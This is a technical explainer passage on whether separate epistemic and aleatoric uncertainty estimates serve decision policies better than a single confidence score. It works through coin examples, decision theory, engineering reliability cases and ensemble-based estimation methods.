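# Separate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty estimates or a single confidence score: which serves decision policies better

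## What a confidence score says and what it leaves out

A predictive model takes an input, such as a photograph or a list of symptoms, and returns probabilities for the possible outcomes. A person or another program then accepts the answer, orders a further test, passes the case on or declines to answer. Uncertainty quantification is the field of statistics and machine learning that measures how uncertain such predictions are. The simplest way to report this uncertainty is a confidence score, a single number for each prediction. Many researchers recommend two numbers instead, one for uncertainty from chance and one for uncertainty from the model's lack of knowledge. They disagree about how often using two numbers leads to better actions.

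Someone has tossed one coin 198 times and counted 99 heads. Nobody has ever tossed a second coin, which could be fair, slightly bent or double-headed. A careful forecaster puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 0.5 in both cases, in the first because the record supports it and in the second because nothing favours either side. *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2021), a survey of the field, uses nearly the same example. It also cites the statistician Ronald Fisher, who pointed out that knowing two chances to be equal is very different from not knowing the chances at all.

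A model's predictive distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to the outcomes after averaging over everything it is unsure of. For the untossed coin, the forecaster considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally plausible. For the tossed coin, the plausible biases lie mostly between 0.43 and 0.57. The average is 0.5 in both cases. Averaging discards the spread of candidate answers, which statisticians call a second-order distribution, meaning a distribution over possible predictive distributions.

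Most confidence scores are computed directly from the predictive distribution. A widely used one is the probability of the top class, the outcome the model considers most likely. Another is the entropy of the whole distribution, defined below. Language models can also write out a percentage when a user asks how sure they are. According to a tutorial by CREATIS-MYRIAD, a medical-imaging research group, modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, so their top-class probabilities exceed the rate at which they are right. Developers can correct this afterwards by rescaling the probabilities to improve calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right.

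Calibration does not distinguish a coin with a long record of about half heads from an untested coin. Suppose a laboratory has a thousand coins of the first kind and a thousand of the second, whose probabilities of landing heads are spread evenly from 0 to 1. About half the coins in each group will land heads on the next toss, so a forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for both groups.

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. For example, a policy might have the system answer when the top-class probability is at least 0.8 and hand the case to a person otherwise. A policy that receives only the confidence score has to treat the two coins alike. This is fine for a bet on the next toss, since the odds are the same, but it may be better to treat them differently if the rules allow a practice toss first.

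### Splitting the doubt in two

Aleatoric uncertainty is doubt about an outcome that would remain even if we fully knew the process generating it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which process generates the outcome. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) explains that the words mean "relating to chance" and "relating to knowledge". Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate purely epistemic uncertainty with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A reader who knows no Swahili may be as unsure of the answer as of a coin toss, but can look it up in a dictionary. Total uncertainty is the overall doubt in a prediction, and under the standard measures it is the sum of the two.

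For outcomes that fall into classes, the standard measure is entropy. The entropy H of a distribution is the sum of −p ln p over all outcomes. It is zero when one outcome is certain and 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) when two outcomes are equally likely. The unit is the nat. Write Y for the outcome and θ for the unknown process, which here is the coin's bias. Then:

H(Y) = E[H(Y | θ)] + I(Y; θ)

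The left side is total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the expected conditional entropy. It is the entropy of a toss under each possible bias, averaged in proportion to how plausible each bias is. The last term is the epistemic part, the mutual information between the outcome and the process. It measures how much seeing one toss is expected to reduce uncertainty about the bias.

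For the untossed coin, the average entropy over all biases from 0 to 1 is exactly 0.5 nats. Subtracting this from the total of 0.693 leaves an epistemic part of 0.193. For the tossed coin, a forecaster who started with no preference among biases and then saw 99 heads and 99 tails holds a Beta(100,100) belief, a narrow bell-shaped curve around 0.5. The average entropy under this belief is 1/101 + 1/102 + … + 1/200, or about 0.6907, which leaves an epistemic part of about 0.0025, nearly eighty times smaller than for the untossed coin. If one more toss of each coin lands heads, the forecast for the untossed coin rises from 0.5 to 0.667, while the forecast for the tossed coin rises only to 0.502.

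For numerical outcomes, such as a distance or a price, the usual measure is variance, and the law of total variance gives a matching split:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ])

The first term on the right averages the noise that remains under each candidate process. The second measures how much the candidates' mean predictions differ. The formula also applies to the coins if we count heads as 1 and tails as 0.

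| | Coin tossed 198 times | Coin never tossed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top-class probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.6907 | 0.500 |
| Epistemic part | 0.0025 | 0.193 |
| Total variance | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.2488 | 0.167 |
| Epistemic part | 0.0012 | 0.083 |

Every single-number summary of the predictive distribution is the same for both coins, so only the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty distinguishes them. In the table, the entropy measure attributes 72% of the uncertainty to chance even when nothing is known about the coin's bias, because the toss would be hard to predict under most possible biases. Researchers disagree about whether this is a sensible way to score complete ignorance.

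A neural network does not provide a probability distribution over θ, so practitioners often approximate one with an ensemble, which is several models trained on the same task. Suppose two models both assign a probability of 0.5 to one of two classes. The total entropy is 0.693, and the epistemic estimate is zero because the models agree. If one model assigns 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5 and the total entropy is still 0.693, but each model's own entropy is 0.325. The remaining 0.368 counts as epistemic.

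### From risk analysis to machine learning

Engineers were using this distinction in the 1990s, before machine learning researchers adopted it, when estimating the chances of earthquakes, structural failures and leaks. Hüllermeier and Waegeman trace the terms to this literature, including a 1996 paper by Stephen Hora on eliciting probabilities from experts, with an example from hazardous waste management. Hora argued that which kind of uncertainty a quantity has depends on the purpose of the study as well as on physical properties. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) describes a similarly practical convention, in which uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not.

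A US National Academies panel that reviewed guidance on seismic hazard analysis also asked early on why the two kinds of uncertainty needed separate treatment, and how far to carry the separation, both in the analysis and in the decisions based on it. Engineers still use the distinction. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) calls accurate modelling of both kinds critical for decisions made under uncertainty.

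*Reliable Classification* (Senge, Bösner and colleagues, 2014) introduced an early machine-learning method that gives separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Its motivating example is a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis. If the doubt comes from knowing too little about the disease, the doctor can consult the literature or ask a colleague before deciding. The method was tested on records of 1,199 patients with chest pain, 135 of whom had coronary heart disease. When the classifier could abstain on the patients with the highest uncertainty, its accuracy on the rest rose. This result gives only limited support for separating the two estimates, because the classifier ranked patients by their sum and wasn't compared with a single score, such as the ordinary predicted probability of disease.

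Kendall and Gal (2017) brought the distinction into deep learning with *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* They studied models that label each pixel of an image or estimate its depth. They argued that large datasets remove most epistemic uncertainty, so modelling the aleatoric part is often most effective, but that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data. One of their motivating examples was a fatal 2016 crash in which an assisted-driving system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. They suggested that a high level of uncertainty might have led the system to a better decision. The example is a good argument for measuring uncertainty, but a single reliable uncertainty score would have been enough for that purpose.

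In their 2021 survey, Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of an agent's uncertainty might be irrelevant if the agent has to decide immediately. They see a case for distinguishing epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty when the agent can refuse or delay the decision, or can act specifically to reduce its uncertainty.

### One number or two

For decision policies, the question is whether a policy that receives separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates does better than one that receives a single number from the same model. The comparison also has to specify which single number is used.

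The model has to be the same because methods that produce a split often improve the predictions too. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) saw this in a large benchmark run with their software package *probly*, when they used uncertainty to choose which images from a standard dataset to label next. Ensembles clearly beat a single network, but mainly because they were stronger predictors. Even when they chose images at random, they did about as well as the best single-network strategy. A fair baseline for a split computed from an ensemble is therefore a single score computed from that ensemble's averaged prediction. Comparing the ensemble with a single network is still useful for judging whether the ensemble and its split together are worth the extra computation.

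The choice of single number matters because different decisions need different ones. Bickford Smith and colleagues start from a loss function, which assigns a cost to each combination of action and outcome. They measure uncertainty as the lowest expected loss any action can achieve under the model's predicted probabilities. For a numerical guess with squared error as the loss, this gives the variance. For a forecast scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome, it gives the entropy. The same method gives one minus the top-class probability for a guess scored only as right or wrong.

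Top-class probability and entropy can rank the same two cases in opposite orders. Suppose a diagnostic model gives one patient 0.5 for each of two diseases, and gives another patient 0.6 for one disease and 0.1 for each of four others. The second diagnosis is more certain by top-class probability but less certain by entropy, which is 1.228 for the second patient and 0.693 for the first. So if separate epistemic and aleatoric estimates beat entropy in an experiment, they still may not beat top-class probability.

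People who favour separate estimates expect different causes of doubt to call for different actions. The CREATIS-MYRIAD tutorial gives the example of a clinician with a doubtful prediction. High aleatoric uncertainty means the case itself is ambiguous, and other tests may clear it up. High epistemic uncertainty means the model may be failing on this patient, so the clinician should not rely on it. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) calls the split crucial for decisions because more data will not help when the doubt is mainly aleatoric. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating both estimates, recommends the epistemic part for choosing which examples to label, but total uncertainty for ordinary prediction, where both kinds of doubt are equally good reasons to be unsure.

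*Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) argues that a split is only useful if it supports different operational decisions. Its routing scheme accepts the model's answer when both uncertainty estimates are low, sends ambiguous cases to review, marks cases with high epistemic uncertainty as candidates for more data, and abstains when both estimates are high. The model was most accurate on the cases sent to review, more accurate even than on those where its answer was accepted. This suggests that the two estimates carry different information, but it is less clear that the cases the model gets right most often are a good use of reviewers' time.

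The opposing expectation is that the two estimates are too alike, too unreliable or too demanding to compute to add much. An ensemble of five networks takes roughly five times as much computation to train and run as one. Bickford Smith and colleagues add that the standard formulas only estimate how much doubt further data would remove, and that these estimates can be highly inaccurate. In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, a single network was "highly competitive" at deciding which images to leave unanswered, although several methods clearly beat it at spotting images of an unfamiliar kind. Both of these results compare different models, so they are weak evidence about the split itself. The team's test of choosing examples to label gives cleaner evidence because it compared total and epistemic uncertainty within the same method. Total uncertainty did at least as well, even though epistemic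 uncertainty should in theory suit this task better.

A study of facial expressions by Inoshita and Ueno (2026), *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, gives some support to both expectations. They trained an ensemble of five image models on faces, each labelled with an emotion by ten people. Their policy rejects an image if its epistemic uncertainty is high. If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, it reports the face as ambiguous, and if neither is high, it accepts the top label. At the same rate of rejecting images unlike the training data, this policy kept about 1.8 times as many ambiguous faces as one using a single uncertainty score.

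The two estimates overlapped considerably, though. The aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.66 with disagreement among the human labellers, but the epistemic estimate, which is supposed to track something else, reached 0.59. The epistemic estimate was also not especially good at the detection it is meant for. On the most heavily corrupted images, it averaged 0.70 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Inoshita and Ueno also acknowledge that top-class probability is competitive when the only goal is to reject likely errors. Their policy rejects images using the epistemic estimate alone, so much of the 1.8-fold gain may come from choosing a better single number for that step. The policy uses the aleatoric estimate only afterwards, to decide which of the remaining faces to report as ambiguous.

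## When a decision depends on more than the predicted probability

Splitting the uncertainty cannot improve a single decision by someone who maximises expected utility and has no later use for what the outcome reveals. This can be proved in one line, so this part of the disagreement needs no experiment to settle.

### One decision with nothing to learn

Suppose a decision-maker chooses an action a, an outcome y follows, and the utility u(a, y) measures how good the result is. The decision-maker does not know the process θ that generates the outcome but holds a belief π(θ) about how plausible each candidate is. To value an action, an expected-utility maximiser calculates its expected utility under each candidate process and averages the results:

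Σ_θ π(θ) Σ_y p(y | θ) u(a, y) = Σ_y u(a, y) [Σ_θ π(θ) p(y | θ)]

The two sides are equal because expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so the order of averaging doesn't matter. The bracket on the right is the predictive distribution, which is the only part of the belief the calculation uses. If two beliefs share a predictive distribution, every action has the same expected utility under both, regardless of how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. A ticket that costs 0.45 and pays 1 on heads has an expected profit of 0.05 for both the coin with 198 recorded tosses and the coin nobody has tossed.

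The US panel on seismic hazard analysis makes the same point in *Treatment of Uncertainty* (National Academies Press). Uncertainty about the result of a coin flip is entirely aleatoric before the flip and epistemic after it, until someone looks. The amount of uncertainty is the same, so a rational person should accept the same bets in both cases.

The proof shows that the predictive distribution is enough, but not that a single number is. With two possible outcomes, one number is also enough, because the probability of one outcome fixes the probability of the other. With three outcomes, it may not be. Suppose a model gives one patient a 0.6 chance of a cold and a 0.4 chance of flu, and gives another a 0.6 chance of a cold and a 0.4 chance of meningitis. Both patients have the same most likely diagnosis, top-class probability and entropy, but only the second needs urgent treatment. The doctor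 needs to know which disease has the remaining 0.4 probability, and splitting the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts would not show this.

How much of the distribution to report depends on who will use it. *Bayesian Prediction for Artificial Intelligence* (2013) gives the example of a scientist who measures the strength of steel without knowing what engineers will build with it. The scientist should report a full distribution so that each user can apply their own utility function. *Safe Probability* (2016) describes the opposite case, where a decision-maker wants only the expected value of some quantity and can leave the rest of the distribution unspecified.

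### Preferring known odds

Not everyone wants to maximise expected utility. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. Many people would rather bet on the urn with the known mix, whichever colour wins the prize. No single set of probabilities explains this preference, because it implies that red and black each have a probability below 0.5 in the unknown urn, yet the two must add up to 1. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion.

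Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji gave it a convenient mathematical form in 2005. Their decision-maker calculates the expected utility of an action under each candidate process, applies a curved function φ to each result, and only then averages:

V(a) = E_π[φ(E[u(a, Y) | θ])]

If φ is a straight line, this reduces to ordinary expected utility. If φ bends downwards, as a square root does, the decision-maker dislikes actions whose expected utility varies from one candidate process to another. Suppose φ is the square root and a free bet pays 1 on heads. If the coin is known to be fair, the bet's value is √0.5, or 0.707. If the coin's probability of heads, b, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the value is the average of √b, or 0.667. This decision-maker would give up the bet on the second coin for a sure payment of 0.444, but would want 0.5 to give up the bet on the first. When the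 candidate processes differ only slightly, the discount from expected utility is roughly proportional to its epistemic variance. A policy with these preferences can therefore use a separate epistemic estimate even in a one-off decision.

The usual objection is that such preferences are inconsistent over time. Suppose the decision-maker flips a fair coin to decide whether to bet on heads or tails for the untested coin. The chance of winning is ½b + ½(1 − b) = ½ whatever the bias b, so the ambiguity disappears and the bet is worth a sure 0.5. But once the fair coin has landed, the decision-maker holds an ordinary bet on the untested coin and would now exchange it for 0.444, despite having learned nothing about that coin. The preference also lowers total winnings in the long run. Someone who accepts a sure 0.45 in place of each of a thousand bets on untested coins gives up about 50 in total,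 if the biases are spread evenly.

That last condition is the best defence of ambiguity aversion. A forecaster who is unsure whether the biases are spread evenly may have good reason to demand a margin. But the argument adds a new preference and doesn't show that maximising expected utility is a mistake. For someone who maximises expected utility, the case for two numbers has to come from decisions that are linked to one another.

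### What a second round adds

Suppose a player has two tosses and scores a point for each head. Before each toss, the player chooses between a coin known to be fair and the untested coin. A player who uses the fair coin twice expects 1.0 points.

A player who starts with the untested coin also expects 0.5 points from the first toss. If it lands heads, the chance of another head rises to 2/3, so the player keeps the coin. If it lands tails, the chance falls to 1/3, so the player switches to the fair coin. The expected total is

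0.5 + (½ × 2/3) + (½ × ½) = 1.083

The gain of 0.083 comes entirely from being able to act on the result of the first toss, and it equals the epistemic variance of the untested coin. If the two coins start with the same probability m, and the player keeps the coin after heads and drops it after tails, the gain is E[b²] − m², which is the variance of b. For the coin with 99 heads in 198 tosses, the same strategy gains only 0.0012.

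A policy given only the current probability of heads for each coin has no basis for choosing which coin to try first. If it picks the first coin at random and receives updated probabilities afterwards, which let it switch after a failure, its expected score is 1.042 points.

Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) show in *From Predictions to Decisions* how this loss grows with the number of options. In their example, a player has K options, of which K − 1 succeed half the time and one either always succeeds or always fails, with equal probability. A player who knows which option is unusual does best by trying it first and keeping it if it works, which raises the expected success rate from 0.5 to 0.75 in every later round. A player who knows only that each option has a predicted probability of 0.5 has to search for the unusual one, which takes a number of rounds proportional to K. Each round of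 delay reduces the expected number of successes by 0.25. Exploration algorithms are designed to avoid this kind of loss.

However, a high epistemic estimate alone does not make an option worth trying. If the known coin in the two-toss game lands heads with probability 0.6, starting with the untested coin yields an expected 1.133 points, less than the 1.2 from using the known coin twice. Starting with the untested coin is better only when the known coin's probability of heads is below 5/9. The value of learning depends on the alternatives and on how many decisions remain, and an uncertainty estimate includes neither.

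The National Academies seismic panel reached a similar conclusion about building design, citing a 1995 study by Veneziano. If engineers expect the average estimate of earthquake hazard to stay the same over a project's lifetime, they should base decisions on that average alone. If the average may change, they should consider how, because a higher estimate in ten years could force the owner into an expensive retrofit, while a lower one would bring only a modest benefit. According to the panel, the decision depends on how much of the total uncertainty future evidence might resolve, rather than how much of it is epistemic today.

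### Errors that repeat

Links between outcomes matter even when nobody learns anything along the way. Suppose a system predicts a quantity, such as the daily cost of running a plant, and its owner cares about the total over T days. The daily noise has variance A and is independent from one day to the next. The system is also unsure of the true average cost, with variance E, and whatever error it makes about that average is the same every day. The variance of the total is then

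Var(total) = T × A + T² × E

Noise partly cancels over many days because good days offset bad ones, but the error from a mistaken average accumulates. The table compares two systems that report the same variance for a single day.

| | Mostly aleatoric | Mostly epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric variance per day | 9 | 1 |
| Epistemic variance | 1 | 9 |
| Total variance for one day | 10 | 10 |
| Variance of the 100-day total | 10,900 | 90,100 |
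| Standard deviation of the 100-day total | 104 | 300 |

An owner who knew only the daily variance of 10 and treated the days as independent would calculate a standard deviation of about 32, which is far too low in both cases. A reserve of two standard deviations should be about 209 in the first case and 600 in the second. The split does not change the expected total, so an owner who cares only about that can ignore it. The split matters when the owner has a reserve to set, a budget that must not run out or another reason to fear bad totals, and risk-averse policies are meant for these situations.

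Structural engineers have long worried about this effect. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) argue that the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty matters partly because epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another. Suppose a platform hangs from three cables and falls only if all three break. If each cable has a known failure probability of 0.1 and the cables fail independently, the platform falls with probability 0.001. Now suppose all three come from one batch of steel, which is equally likely to be perfect or to give each cable a failure probability of 0.2. Each cable's overall failure probability is still 0.1, but the platform falls with probability 0.004, four times as often, because the cables may share a weakness.

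Ignoring a shared unknown can also make a structure look more dangerous than it is. If the platform fell whenever any cable broke, its probability of falling would be 0.271 with independent cables and 0.244 with the shared batch. *The Ergodicity Assumption in Performance-Based Engineering* (Beck, Bose and Rodrigues, 2024) examines a version of this problem that arises over time. The shape of the ground motion changes from one earthquake to the next, but an uncertain property of the building stays the same through all of them. A common formula averages over both to get an annual failure rate, then treats failures in different years as independent, even though the unchanging property makes them dependent. Suppose a building is equally likely to have an annual collapse probability of 0 or 0.02. Averaging these first gives 0.01 a year and a 50-year collapse probability of 0.395, but the correct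 answer is 0.318, which comes from calculating the 50-year probability for each case and then averaging.

In practice the two kinds of uncertainty mix within a single model. Li and colleagues give the example of wind loads. Engineers estimate the long-term statistics of these loads from past records. The wind is random, but any error in the estimated statistics affects the prediction for every storm a building will face.

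### Predicting several outcomes together

A joint predictive distribution accounts for both the value of learning and the build-up of shared errors. It gives probabilities for combinations of outcomes, such as the results of two tosses of the same coin. The probability of two heads is 1/4 for the fair coin, but 1/3 for the untested coin, where a first head makes a second more likely. The difference of 1/12, or about 0.083, is again the epistemic variance and the gain in the two-toss game. A marginal prediction, which covers one outcome at a time, is 0.5 for both coins.

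Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, explain the idea with a drawing that some people see as a rabbit and others as a duck. A network gives each label a probability of 0.5. If the drawing is truly ambiguous, learning one person's answer says nothing about the next person's, and each of the four possible pairs of answers has a probability of 0.25. If the network simply lacks training, one answer settles the matter, so "rabbit, rabbit" and "duck, duck" each have a probability of 0.5 and mixed pairs have none. A conventional network gives no joint prediction of its own. Multiplying its marginal predictions treats every drawing as truly ambiguous. To get a useful joint prediction, Osband and colleagues use a network whose output also depends on a random index z. They multiply the label probabilities for each value of z and only then average:

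P(y₁, …, y_τ) = E_z[p(y₁ | x₁, z) × … × p(y_τ | x_τ, z)]

An ensemble fits the same formula if z selects one of its models.

The one-shot argument applies again when predictions are joint. If y stands for the whole sequence of outcomes that matter, an expected-utility maximiser choosing a single action needs only the predictive distribution of that sequence. Wen and colleagues also prove that a good approximation is enough. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, acting on an approximate joint prediction lowers expected reward by at most √(2d), where d is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the approximation is from the ideal prediction. A divergence of 0.005 nats therefore lowers expected reward by at most 0.1.

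Good marginal predictions don't guarantee good decisions when a decision involves several outcomes. Osband and colleagues prove that a network can have a small marginal error and still lead to actions no better than random guesses in some decision problem. Their proof shows that such problems exist but doesn't establish how often they arise in practice.

Another theorem by Wen and colleagues concerns forecasters who need only marginal predictions but must keep updating them. If each coin lands heads on its next toss, the forecast for the previously untested coin should move much further than the forecast for the tossed coin, and a system that has stored only 0.5 for each cannot make both updates. The theorem applies to any system that updates its stored parameters from each new example without rereading the old ones. If such a system's future marginal predictions fall short of the ideal by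 no more than ε nats in total, its parameters must retain all but ε nats of the information the past data provide about future outcomes jointly.

For repeated choices among K options, they bound regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. Their method simulates τ outcomes for every option from the joint prediction, draws one set of success rates consistent with them, and picks the option that looks best. Over T rounds, regret is at most

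√(½ K T ln K) + (K/√(2τ) + √(2ε)) T

where ε is now the error in the joint prediction. The guarantee is loose. With ten options, the system has to simulate 5,000 outcomes per option before the term K/√(2τ) falls to 0.1 per round. The theorem shows that good joint predictions are enough for efficient exploration, without showing that a system needs anything so detailed.

Some evidence suggests that real networks with similar marginal predictions can differ in the quality of their joint predictions. *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark built on synthetic problems, found clear differences among methods when it scored joint predictions of ten labels. Osband and colleagues added a small extra network to a standard image classifier. Its marginal predictions stayed about as good as before, but its joint predictions became better than those of an ensemble of 100 networks. The unmodified classifier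 was a fair baseline for prediction quality, but this comparison did not test a decision policy.

Wen and colleagues also report a dissenting finding from Wang and colleagues (2021) that, in practice, joint scores depend almost entirely on marginal scores. One reason may be how researchers choose test inputs. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that when inputs are complex and drawn at random, researchers may need a very large number of them to detect differences that marginal scores miss. Two random photographs may have so little in common that an error on one barely helps predict an error on the other. Joint predictions should therefore matter most when a system repeatedly handles the same or closely related cases.

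### Starting from the loss

Bickford Smith and colleagues, in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, go further and argue that machine learning researchers should stop thinking in terms of the two-part view because both terms have too many meanings. Researchers use "aleatoric" for the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the uncertainty that would remain after infinite data, and the average entropy of the candidate models, all of which can differ. They use "epistemic" for a similar range of things.

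Their alternative measures uncertainty by the lowest achievable expected loss, so the same prediction can be more or less uncertain depending on the decision. One example fits a small model to two points, with values near −1 and 1. Under squared error, the uncertainty is the variance, which is about 0.02 at both points. A second loss multiplies squared error by the outcome when the outcome is positive and by zero otherwise, which might suit a river forecast that matters only when the water is high. Under this loss, the uncertainty is about 0.019 at the positive point and practically zero at the negative point, where errors add no loss.

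Write h_n for this uncertainty after n observations. The part that m further observations would remove is

h_n − E[h_{n+m}]

How much an uncertainty can be reduced depends on the loss, how the model learns from data, and which data it will collect. The standard epistemic measure, mutual information, doesn't account for the data collection plan and assumes that the model learns by exact Bayesian updating.

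Bickford Smith and colleagues used a fair coin to show how badly mutual information can misjudge the uncertainty that more data will remove. Their forecaster learns the coin's bias from 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 tosses. If the forecaster starts out considering all biases equally likely and the first toss lands heads, the forecast is 0.667, the total entropy is 0.637 nats and the mutual information is 0.137. Subtracting the mutual information from the total entropy suggests that more data will lower the entropy to about 0.5, but because the coin is fair, more data will raise it to 0.693. The estimate is right on average over all the coins the forecaster considers possible, but it can be badly wrong for a particular coin. The error shrinks with more tosses.

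In the same tests, mutual information was the better estimate of how much the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that this is why mutual information outperformed total entropy, the natural single-score baseline, as a rule for choosing which examples to label, even though total entropy was often the better estimate of how much uncertainty would eventually disappear. They do not claim that mutual information always does better, and total uncertainty did at least as well in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues.

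Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, accept the loss-based starting point but use it to defend separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. They take the loss that the true distribution would incur if outcomes followed the model's predictions, average it over the candidate models, and show that the average splits into bias, variance and entropy. With logarithmic loss, the variance term is the mutual information and the entropy term is the usual aleatoric measure. Other losses produce other published measures, so on this account competing definitions of epistemic uncertainty correspond to different decision problems.

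Like a single score, separate epistemic and aleatoric estimates cannot reveal a model's bias. Suppose every model in an ensemble gives an outcome a probability of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.5. The epistemic estimate is zero, the aleatoric estimate is 0.325 nats, and the bias is 0.368 nats. Calculating the bias requires the true distribution, so only a comparison with real outcomes can reveal it. Bickford Smith and colleagues likewise insist on external evaluation before trusting a model's uncertainty.

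### What two numbers leave out

If the candidate processes include the true one, the full belief π(θ) is sufficient for any sequence of decisions. It determines the joint predictions, and Bayes' rule can update it with each new observation without using earlier data again. An aleatoric and an epistemic estimate summarise this belief, so they can omit information that a decision needs.

Wen and colleagues give the example of a service that recommends two films and succeeds if the viewer enjoys at least one. The viewer is equally likely to be either of two types, and the service does not know which. The table shows the probability that each type enjoys each film.

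| Film | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

If the service ranks the films by their average, it recommends C and D, which disappoint the viewer completely about 13% of the time. Recommending A and B is almost certain to succeed, because each type of viewer loves one of them.

Separate epistemic and aleatoric estimates for each film would not solve this problem. Nearly all the uncertainty about films A and B is epistemic. An exact copy of A would have the same average and the same two uncertainty estimates as B, but recommending it alongside A would succeed only half the time. The service needs to know whether its possible errors about two films occur together or offset each other, and it cannot learn that from estimates made for each film on its own.

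The summary can fail even for a single coin. Suppose the untested coin's bias is either 0.211 or 0.789, with equal probability. It has the same average and the same two parts of the variance as a coin whose bias is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the two coins are worth the same in the two-toss game. In a very long game, though, a player who can always switch to a fair coin will average about 0.644 heads per toss when the bias has two possible values and 0.625 when it is spread evenly.

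How much uncertainty counts as epistemic can also depend on a modelling choice that leaves the prediction unchanged. The seismic panel compares a model that treats earthquakes in a region as random with one that represents individual faults whose positions are uncertain. Where little is known about the faults, both models give about the same average hazard, but the fault-based model classifies much more of the uncertainty as epistemic. A safety rule that adds a margin for epistemic uncertainty would therefore require a stronger building under the fault-based model.

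Developers who already have an ensemble can often use the disagreement among its models without summarizing it in an epistemic score. To choose two films, for example, the service can compute each model's probability that a given pair will succeed, average these probabilities across the models, and recommend the pair with the highest average.

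## How the two kinds of uncertainty are estimated, and how well they are separated

The coin calculations start from a known belief about each coin's bias. A neural network doesn't come with one, so developers have to construct a substitute, and the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on how they construct it. They mostly use ensembles or approximations of them that need less compute, networks that output a variance, evidential networks, or distances from the training data.

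### Ensembles and dropout

To build an ensemble, developers usually train the same network several times from different random starting weights. Each network then gives its own class probabilities for a new input, such as a photograph of a skin lesion.

| | Mole | Melanoma | Other | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.802 |
| Network 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.898 |
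| Network 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.802 |
| Averaged probabilities | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.943 |

Total uncertainty, the entropy of the averaged probabilities, is 0.943. The aleatoric estimate, the average of the three networks' entropies, is 0.834. The epistemic estimate is the difference, 0.109.

Small ensembles make this estimate unstable. With only the first two networks, it would be 0.007, about a sixteenth as large. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that developers rarely have the computing resources for more than five to ten networks, so an ensemble will miss some plausible predictions, which affects the epistemic estimate in particular. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, discuss an alternative that averages the divergence between every pair of networks, but the computation it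 needs grows with the square of the ensemble's size. They propose a single score that takes less computation and already accounts for disagreement, because it compares the gap between the top two classes with the spread of the networks' predictions.

Monte Carlo dropout requires training only one network instead of several. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. If developers leave it on afterwards, repeated runs on the same input give different answers, which they can treat as an ensemble. Each prediction still needs many runs, and these tend to be too alike. Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, suggest that methods based on a single training run produce too little variety, so some epistemic uncertainty ends up in the aleatoric estimate.

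### Networks that output a variance

A network that predicts a number can also output a variance. Training rewards the network for giving high probability to the observed values, so it learns to output a large variance where its errors are usually large. The extra output adds almost no computation, but it provides only an aleatoric estimate. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of optical pulse signals, obtains an epistemic estimate by adding dropout and applying the law of total variance to repeated runs. Suppose three runs predict heart rates of 70, 72 and 77 beats per minute, with variances of 16, 20 and 24. The aleatoric estimate is the average variance, 20, and the epistemic estimate is the variance of the predicted rates, 8.7.

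This method can attribute errors caused by a poor model to noise in the data. If developers fit straight lines to a curved relationship, all the lines miss the curve in much the same way. Their predictions are similar, so the epistemic estimate is low, and the variance output treats the errors as noise. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) show in *Position* that this kind of bias makes aleatoric estimates too high and epistemic ones too low across the widely used methods.

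### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs a second-order distribution directly. For two classes, it outputs two positive numbers that act like counts of past outcomes and define a Beta distribution, as in the earlier example of the coin with 198 tosses. For more classes, it uses a Dirichlet distribution. Outputs of (2, 2) and (50, 50) both predict a probability of 0.5, but the epistemic part is 0.110 nats for the first and 0.005 for the second. Exact formulas give both the epistemic and aleatoric parts from one run of one network.

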